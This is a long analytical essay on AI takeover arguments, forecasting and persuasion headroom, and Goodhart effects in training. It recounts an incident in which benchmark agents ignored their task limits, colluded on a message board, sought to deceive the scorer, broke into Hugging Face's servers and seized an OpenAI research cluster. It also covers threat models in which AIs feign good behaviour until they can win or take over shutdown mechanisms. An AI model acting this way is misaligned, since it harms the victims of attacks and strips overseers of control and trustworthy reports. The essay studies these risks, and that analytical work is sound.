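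Physical steps would also slow the machine down, since thinking faster doesn't make parts arrive sooner. Ricón concedes that without nanotechnology the machine needs either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots, and he is unsure that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He also expects an advanced system to be too large for ordinary computers, so it could copy itself only to big data centres, which their owners could defend. Some of his reviewers disagreed, pointing out that a system can spread its work over distant machines, though more slowly, and that engineers may find ways to shrink it. Ricón accepted that he could be wrong about this.

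His argument does support the claim that if a hostile system of this kind had plenty of time and nobody found it, it could cause a catastrophe without any of the abilities that critics find hardest to believe in. The argument does not show how likely the system would be to get that much time.

### Very many human-level machines

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, assumes that each machine is even less capable. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems can do only what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. He thinks they could still overpower humanity because there would be so many of them.

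Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything here.

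Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could switch the computers off. He expects the AI systems to behave well for as long as people are giving them more work and equipment, much as an oppressed population usually avoids attacking its government until it has a real chance of winning. The AI systems would also need somewhere safe from shutdown. A human ally could rent a building full of servers for them, which would legally be that person's property. Or they could stay in a company's data centre and pretend to do their jobs.

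Another objection is that rival companies and governments would own different AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems sided with each other against people. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, because any systems that stayed loyal could help people catch those that rebelled. He asks readers to grant the assumption and leaves its defense to later essays.

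Karnofsky's figure for the number of copies could easily be too high, because a system that reasons at length about each task costs more to run. But the argument depends less on this figure than it seems to, since even a hundredth of it would be several million skilled workers on the job around the clock.

### Losing influence gradually

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that disaster probably won't come from a powerful, malicious machine that surprises its makers. *What failure looks like* describes failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is not always what they want. For example, a school system might use AI to raise test scores and see them rise for years while pupils learn less and less. If the same thing happened throughout business and government, it could cause a slow catastrophe. In the second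 part, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, much as competition does in an economy or an ecosystem. These patterns could eventually dominate a system's behaviour and cause a sudden breakdown.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. He imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to remove them.

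For most of this story, the AI systems need only be good and cheap enough that people keep handing them work. They don't need a secret plan or any special talent for hacking or persuasion. But the story requires people to go on delegating for years. Christiano comes closest here to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can decide how much power to hand over. He describes what could happen if people decided badly. A slow change is easier to notice than a surprise attack, but it may be hard to stop if every company that refuses to delegate loses business to one that does.

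### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running internally. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

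OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet. Some stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one left a request for help in a shared internal system, where other agents found it and replied. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had never released.

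Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in July, that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by any method other than the intended one, so they searched for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

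The attack began in earnest on 11 July, after agents found login details exposed online. They used previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. The attack slowed early the next day, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the METR inquiry identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests.

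### Ability, numbers or weak safeguards?

Few people can find unknown flaws in well-maintained software and combine them into an attack, as the agents did, but expert hackers can. The agents needed no new science or superhuman persuasion. They were also wrong about how OpenAI would score their work, the fact that mattered most to them. A machine with the accurate picture of the world that Ricón imagines would have submitted its flag and stopped.

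Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and shared what they learned with the others. An agent working alone could not have used the results of an experiment that ended its run. But the agents also got in each other's way, and the investigators can't say how much cooperation helped overall. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

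Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that those using the most reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the incident. Some of them tried increasingly risky methods.

These agents also ran without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT set-up made the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for. But it had warnings at the time. Staff saw an agent using a message board in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and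 within days the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

So the agents' hacking skill made the break-in possible, but the attack probably would not have gone nearly as far without their numbers, their persistence, and OpenAI's weak safeguards. This fits Ricón's and Karnofsky's arguments better than it fits a story about a single brilliant machine.

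The incident is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would side with each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined it, often after noting in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task. One hesitated over the lack of authorisation, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what the AI systems of rival companies would do. They also had nothing like the headquarters Karnofsky describes, and ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The attack faded once the coordinators' runs had ended.

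### Would ordinary security be enough?

Critics of the takeover stories can argue that the incident shows the need for better security, and that better security would have been enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad purposes. They would rather strengthen the places where an attack arrives. For example, the best protections against fraudulent emails are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who or what wrote the email. Similarly, Hugging Face could fix its software without knowing the agents' goals.

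Ricón also puts a good deal of hope in resilience. He wants more secure data centres, AI tools that find software flaws before attackers do, stronger defences against engineered diseases, and cooperation among the owners of large computers. He thinks this may be easier than making AI systems reliably safe. Ivan Vendrov, a reviewer, compared this to making self-driving cars safe by building taller barriers along the highway. Ricón agreed that it is normally cheaper to fix one system than to adapt the whole world to it, but he pointed out that resilience also protects against people who build harmful AI on purpose and against a small group that uses an obedient AI to seize power. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its own abilities soon. This strengthens Ricón's case, because one company's safeguards can't restrain a model that anyone can download.

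In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project argues that these defences would fail against a sufficiently capable adversary. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will.

The joke's serious point is that ordinary security relies on assumptions that a superintelligent opponent would break. A company assumes that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, that no attacker will spend a nation's resources attacking it, and that hackers can't overturn the legal system or escape it for good. An intelligence agency can't make these assumptions, so it also tries to make sure its staff are loyal. AI Futures Project thinks developers should likewise make sure their AI systems don't want to harm people, and should treat monitoring and restrictions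 as a way to buy time while the systems are still close to human level. It accepts that these controls might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than humans.

The reply is convincing about insiders. The July attackers ran on OpenAI's own computers, in a test OpenAI had started, so the company was wrong about which systems it could trust before anyone had built a superintelligence. The METR investigators had a similar problem. They had too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

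The reply is less convincing as a general claim that defence is hopeless. Real intelligence agencies have limited staff and money, and good security forces them to choose their targets. An adversary capable enough to beat every defence would succeed by definition, so what matters is how capable it would have to be. For a machine like Ricón's, that may depend on details such as how quickly people respond. After the incident, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could do fifty hours' worth of human thinking in that time. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would remove most of the delay, provided the system had not already gained control of the shutdown mechanism.

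## How much room is there above the best humans? Forecasting and persuasion

How dangerous or useful an AI system could become depends partly on how far it is possible to surpass people at the skills it needs. A task's *headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, but chess turned out to have a great deal. The stories about superintelligence depend most on headroom in forecasting and persuasion, because their machines foresee how people will react and talk them into helping.

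In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people owe their abilities mostly to tools and learning. As part of that argument, they singled out forecasting and persuasion as skills where AI has almost no room to outperform the best humans. Researchers have since compared AI systems with some of the best humans at both.

### Two predictions

The essay argues that in many real-world tasks some error is unavoidable, because the outcome is partly random, and that people already come close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor drew two predictions from this:

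- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

They admit that the predictions are not quite precise. People have small, well-known weaknesses, such as consistently overestimating probabilities or losing patience in a long argument, and the essay doesn't specify how much to allow for these or how large a lead would be meaningful. The forecasting prediction is about well-equipped teams, so an AI's win over one person working alone would not refute it.

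Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls their forecasting prediction "a great test case" and says he has never found a decisive refutation of it. If AI systems reach the level of the best human forecasters and then stop improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If the systems go far beyond that level, he would expect the same elsewhere. Neither inference is strong, because headroom varies so much between tasks. Studying noughts and crosses, for example, would not have shown how much headroom there was in chess.

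### Irreducible error

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that governments in a certain kind of trouble lose 70% of elections, and that nothing anyone can measure distinguishes the losers from the survivors. A forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of defeat scores 0.09 when the government loses and 0.49 when it wins. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody can do better. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, then

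expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is *irreducible error*, which no forecaster could remove because the outcome depends on chance or on facts that nobody can measure. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's mistake. If the true probability is 70%, someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the best possible. If most political questions are like this one, a superintelligence would score only slightly better than a competent human.

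But error that looks irreducible may only come from missing information. Suppose a new kind of poll shows that half of these governments lose 90% of the time and the other half lose 50% of the time. A forecaster with the poll would average 0.17 instead of 0.21, so part of the original error was avoidable. No poll would remove all of it, since some outcomes depend on chance events or on chaos, in which differences too small to measure grow into large ones. Because nobody observes the true chance directly, a forecaster's score doesn't show how much of the error somebody else could have avoided.

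### Surpassed record-holders

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level, because people's abilities differ enormously. The most skilled person in a village of 100 is usually far less skilled than the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better methods raise the record further.

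The history of forecasting fits this pattern. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasts in about 1985 and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better than earlier experts. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of combining forecasts that outperformed individuals. AI Futures Project suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit of forecasting ability at professional pundits in 1980, at single superforecasters in 2010, and at teams without tools in 2020. It expects the limit they now propose, teams with simple tools, to be surpassed too.

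Some people have been much better at forecasting than others. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

This history is good evidence that today's best forecasters are not at the limit, but it doesn't show how far below it they are. In sprinting, a series of new records cut the men's 100-metre time from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of less than 4%. A motorcycle can go much faster than any sprinter because sprinters are limited by human legs. But if forecasting is limited by how predictable events are, a different kind of forecaster will not get around that limit. AI Futures Project partly concedes this, saying that there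 is probably some room above the best humans, but perhaps not much, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

### AI systems against the best forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. It takes others from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price indicates the probability they assign.

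In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, made by the company Cassi AI. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, but they are evidently close. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like judgement, because looking up a lot of data helps on many of the other questions.

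The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute uses a statistical method to estimate how the two would compare, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it provides superforecasts to clients. Its *Not So Fast* also points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. This objection bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they had teams in mind.

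Another problem with the market questions is that a system can do well by repeating the current market price, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. These scores could mean either that the price is already near the limit of what anyone can know, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that nobody has yet found a better method.

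Early results on ForecastBench can also reverse. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by April. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to replace the old human forecasts with a new round from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but had apparently not published any results by November.

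Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In its early 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions that resolved by May. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, so the tournament was much closer to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But the questions went well beyond geopolitics, to subjects such as business and the climate.

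For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the probability that each team gave to what actually happened, and calculates

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so their lead may have been luck. A year earlier, the average was −20.03. If the professionals gave a 50% chance to something that then happened, a score of −20 would mean that the AI team gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 49.4%. The gap was clearer between individual forecasters, since nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI system.

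The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with about fifty questions, open to people and AI systems. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that an AI would win the summer Cup at only 15%. An AI won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, luck plays a large part in who wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to rigorous comparisons.

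Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is weaker evidence of superior accuracy than it seems. Alexander points out in his July post on Astral Codex Ten that an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours for one. The developer told him that he couldn't repeat the feat because the AI had already taken most of the easy money. An AI no more accurate than the best human could therefore profit from its speed, but only while it could still find other traders' mistakes.

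By November, Alexander was writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. He made an exception for conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers told him that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these. Conditional questions matter more to a planner, who has to predict the effects of each possible action. For example, a system that can predict who will win an election can't necessarily predict which actions would change the result.

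Nobody has yet shown that AI has a meaningful lead over a trained human team, and in that sense the prediction has held. But the prediction is that AI will not go far beyond a level it has only just reached, so the real test is beginning. In July, Alexander expected a decisive answer within two years. The systems still have fixable faults. According to Telling the Future, they can't read some web pages that people can, and they sometimes misapply the rules of probability. Human forecasting is changing too, since the best forecasters now use AI for their own research.

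### Estimating the ceiling

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves argues that forecasters are already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. His evidence includes a 2010 study he co-wrote that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' forecasts had only 3% less error for American football games and 6% less for films' box-office takings. If a market that pools many people's knowledge barely improves on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be impossible to eliminate.

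Alexander replied in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He thinks the percentages look small because so little about a football game is predictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Adding the two teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Using a market instead added another 0.4 points, half as much as the records had added. The film model already included how many screens would show each film and how many people were searching for it online.

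Reeves and his co-authors anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at games between a strong team and a weak one, where the result should be easier to predict, and found that the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander is unconvinced, because political events seem much more predictable than sport. Good forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in the football data, but by 0.13 on Metaculus. This shows that the football figures don't carry over directly, but not that there is more room to improve in politics, since the 0.13 is uncertainty that people have already removed.

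Alexander then tries to estimate how far the best possible AI could surpass the best humans at forecasting. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores about 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional superforecasters about 35, and perfect foresight about 100. Samotsvety, perhaps the best human team, scores between 40 and 50. He bases his estimates on three other advances, which he calls anchors.

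| The best possible AI's lead over the best humans is as large as… | Its score | Its average forecast for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| a prediction market's lead over a simple model | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the best possible chess player's lead over top humans | 85 | 62% |

Top chess engines can now start about 2.4 pawns down against the best humans and still play them about evenly. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns in case engines improve. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore supposes that the best possible AI forecaster would lead Samotsvety by about three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals.

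The percentages in the last column are modest. If a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it only 62%, even under the highest of the three ceilings. If the AI is well calibrated, so that events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, its Brier score on such questions is (1 − f)/2, where f is its average forecast for the events that happen. The three ceilings give scores of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25, so at least three-quarters of the market's error on these questions would remain.

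An advantage of this size helps far more over many separate bets than in a secret plan, which might need every one of a series of guesses to be right. Someone who wins 62% of even-money bets will be ahead after a hundred bets about 99% of the time, but has less than a 1% chance of winning ten in a row.

All of these figures are very rough. Alexander calls some of them napkin maths, says that he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations, and jokes that the whole post might be a product of "AI psychosis". The anchors are only analogies, and we can't learn how predictable wars are from chess. The results also depend heavily on Samotsvety's score of 50. That score comes from the group's own account of its record, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals shrinks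 from 15 points to 5, the Samotsvety anchor falls from 65 to 45, and the chess anchor falls to about 55.

Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He also thinks a better forecaster would be better at noticing which questions to ask, such as whether a new virus might cause a pandemic, and that these gains would add up. Some questions may have much less irreducible error than others. For example, he thinks someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could say almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws and political decisions that nobody has made yet.

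By these estimates, the two sides may disagree less about the facts than about what "meaningfully" means. Alexander would be delighted if a market moved from 50% to 54% on events that go on to happen, but that is far less foresight than the machines in the stories have.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion shows a much clearer lead for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, chatted by text with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and measured each persuader's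 effect against a chat with an AI on a neutral subject.

The researchers tried hard to find people who could match the AI. They ran a tournament to select the best of 1,154 ordinary people, hired professional canvassers, and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

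| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the selection tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

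The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were true.

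This result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Superhuman speed, which they say is irrelevant to most tasks, gave the AI a lead over world champions. But the AI did not seem to have discovered a better kind of argument, since it did no better than people when it had to write as they do. The experiments did not include the human teams with tools that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most capable. Each person worked alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text from an AI. A group of debaters with a library of prepared facts might have closed some of the gap.

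The advantage may also be smaller outside text chats. Saying 294 words takes about two minutes, so an AI on the telephone could not deliver information nearly as fast as it can in text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might be more or less persuasive in speech than in writing, and that the persuaders in their experiments were strangers to the participants. People may listen more to a friend or a doctor.

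### Does giving money away count?

Participants in the first three experiments lost nothing by agreeing with a policy, so those experiments don't test whether an AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. The fourth comes closer because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

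Giving away money is against a person's interest only in a narrow sense. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an earlier test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus. They object that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such tests reveal little about whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous. The objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a £1 donation. A donor who gives a pound to help children may be glad to have done so, unlike a guard who releases a dangerous machine knowing that he will go to prison for it.

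The prediction about persuasion therefore hasn't been refuted, but it applies to less of what happens in takeover stories than it appears to. People in these stories seldom have to harm themselves knowingly. The assistant in Ricón's sketch earns a salary, and the person who mixes the proteins in Yudkowsky's doesn't know what they are for. A machine that can deceive people only has to make the harmful act seem worthwhile. The experiments give some reason to worry about this, because participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

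The same experiments don't support the idea that any message would work on almost anyone. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but about half of those who talked to the AI still didn't change sides. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how they used it.

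An AI that keeps talking to the same person might sustain or increase its influence, but nobody has yet tested this over long periods. Researchers are also unlikely to test the prediction about self-interest directly, because no ethics committee would let them try to talk people into ruining themselves. The best evidence may come from fraud. Human criminals already persuade people to hand over their savings, and investigators could compare their success with that of AI systems.

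## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

AI systems have improved fastest at *checkable tasks*, such as writing formal proofs or code with tests, where a computer can easily verify the results. Nearly all the wishes in the stories are open-ended. If practice at proofs and code also makes a system better at running a company or planning a campaign, rapid progress in a few technical fields could produce the broad abilities that the stories assume. If it doesn't, a system could surpass every mathematician and programmer and still run a company poorly.

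### One scale or many

People who expect progress to carry over often picture intelligence as a single quantity. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected that this treats intelligence like loudness, on a scale that runs from small animals up to geniuses, with machines soon to pass them. He asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody has such a ranking, and a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

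He also argued that engineers can't improve every quality of a thing at once, so no single mind will be best at everything. Industrial machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do. This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2017. A single language model translates, writes code and answers medical questions, jobs that separate programs used to do. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed, and a larger budget can improve every part of a car at once.

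Kelly found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially either. Ord shows that this is hard to settle because the answer depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for chess players. But every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially in those odds. A claim that intelligence will explode therefore means little without a stated measure of intelligence.

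Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) has since made Kelly's main point more carefully. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and the two philosophers see no non-arbitrary way to weigh them against each other. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 at proving theorems and 20 at managing staff, while a person scores 50 at both. The system has the higher average (55 to 50) if the two skills count equally, but the person does (50 to about 43) if management counts double.

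Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no person shows. Even within one field, a strange intelligence might have a brilliant insight and then make an error that few people would make. In their example, researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises such pictures will get it badly wrong. Later experiments found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which weakens critics' claim that these errors prove the program understood nothing. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat falling for an optical illusion as evidence that someone lacks general intelligence.

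So neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test is good evidence of how capable a system is overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that far surpasses people in some ways and lags behind them in others is much more likely than one that surpasses them at virtually everything. They also repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that a system with an unfamiliar mix of abilities could catch people off guard if they expect AI to become human-like before it becomes superhuman.

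### Supersized machines

The best-known answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is a joke paper published on 1 April 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues). It claims to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated. Another is that people can become as large as they like by standing on a chair or putting on a thick sweater. A third is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument seriously eight years later, about people who use AI.

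AI Futures Project calls the parody its favourite response to people who think the concept of superintelligence is meaningless. It admits that sizes can be hard to compare, as with a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, but says anyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, it expects some future AI systems to be so far ahead of people that such hard cases won't matter.

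The parody shows that things with many dimensions can still be clearly compared. But the jumbo jet is an easy case because it is larger on every measure, so it doesn't matter how one weighs them. In the earlier example, a system that scored 95 at theorems and 80 at management would beat the person however one weighed the two skills. The snake is a hard case because it is longer but narrower, and it would still be narrower if it were ten times longer.

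A superintelligence, as writers usually define it, would be like the jet because it would have a large lead at practically every cognitive task. One can check that lead task by task without a single scale, so Kelly was wrong to call the idea meaningless. But his objection, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, still removes one reason for expecting such a machine. Height, weight and volume tend to increase together because of simple geometry, but nothing so simple connects skill at algebra with skill at hiring. To learn whether AI abilities increase together, researchers have to look at how developers train the systems and what the systems can then do.

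### Why training favours checkable tasks

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result. The program may run tests on code, compare a maths answer with the known one, or check each step of a formal proof. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

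The method needs many scored attempts. If a thousand copies of a model each attempt a coding problem every ten minutes, they produce 144,000 scored attempts a day. It may take a year to learn whether a shop can make a profit, so its manager gets one score a year, and that score also depends on the location, the economy and the weather. Ord suggests that performance may level off where there is no clean, automatic way to rate the results, perhaps even with unlimited computing power.

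Developers can address this by having people or other AI systems grade the work. But a grader's approval doesn't guarantee that the work is good, and a system trained to win approval may learn to do that instead of doing the task well. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The problem arises even in coding, where *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test.

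### The Goodhart singularity

Tom Reed doubts that once AI can do AI research, superintelligence in every other field will soon follow. Many forecasts, including AI 2027, expect this to happen, perhaps before the system has had much contact with the world outside its data centre. Reed thinks a system with so little outside contact would get ever higher scores on its own tests while improving much less at the things the tests are supposed to measure.

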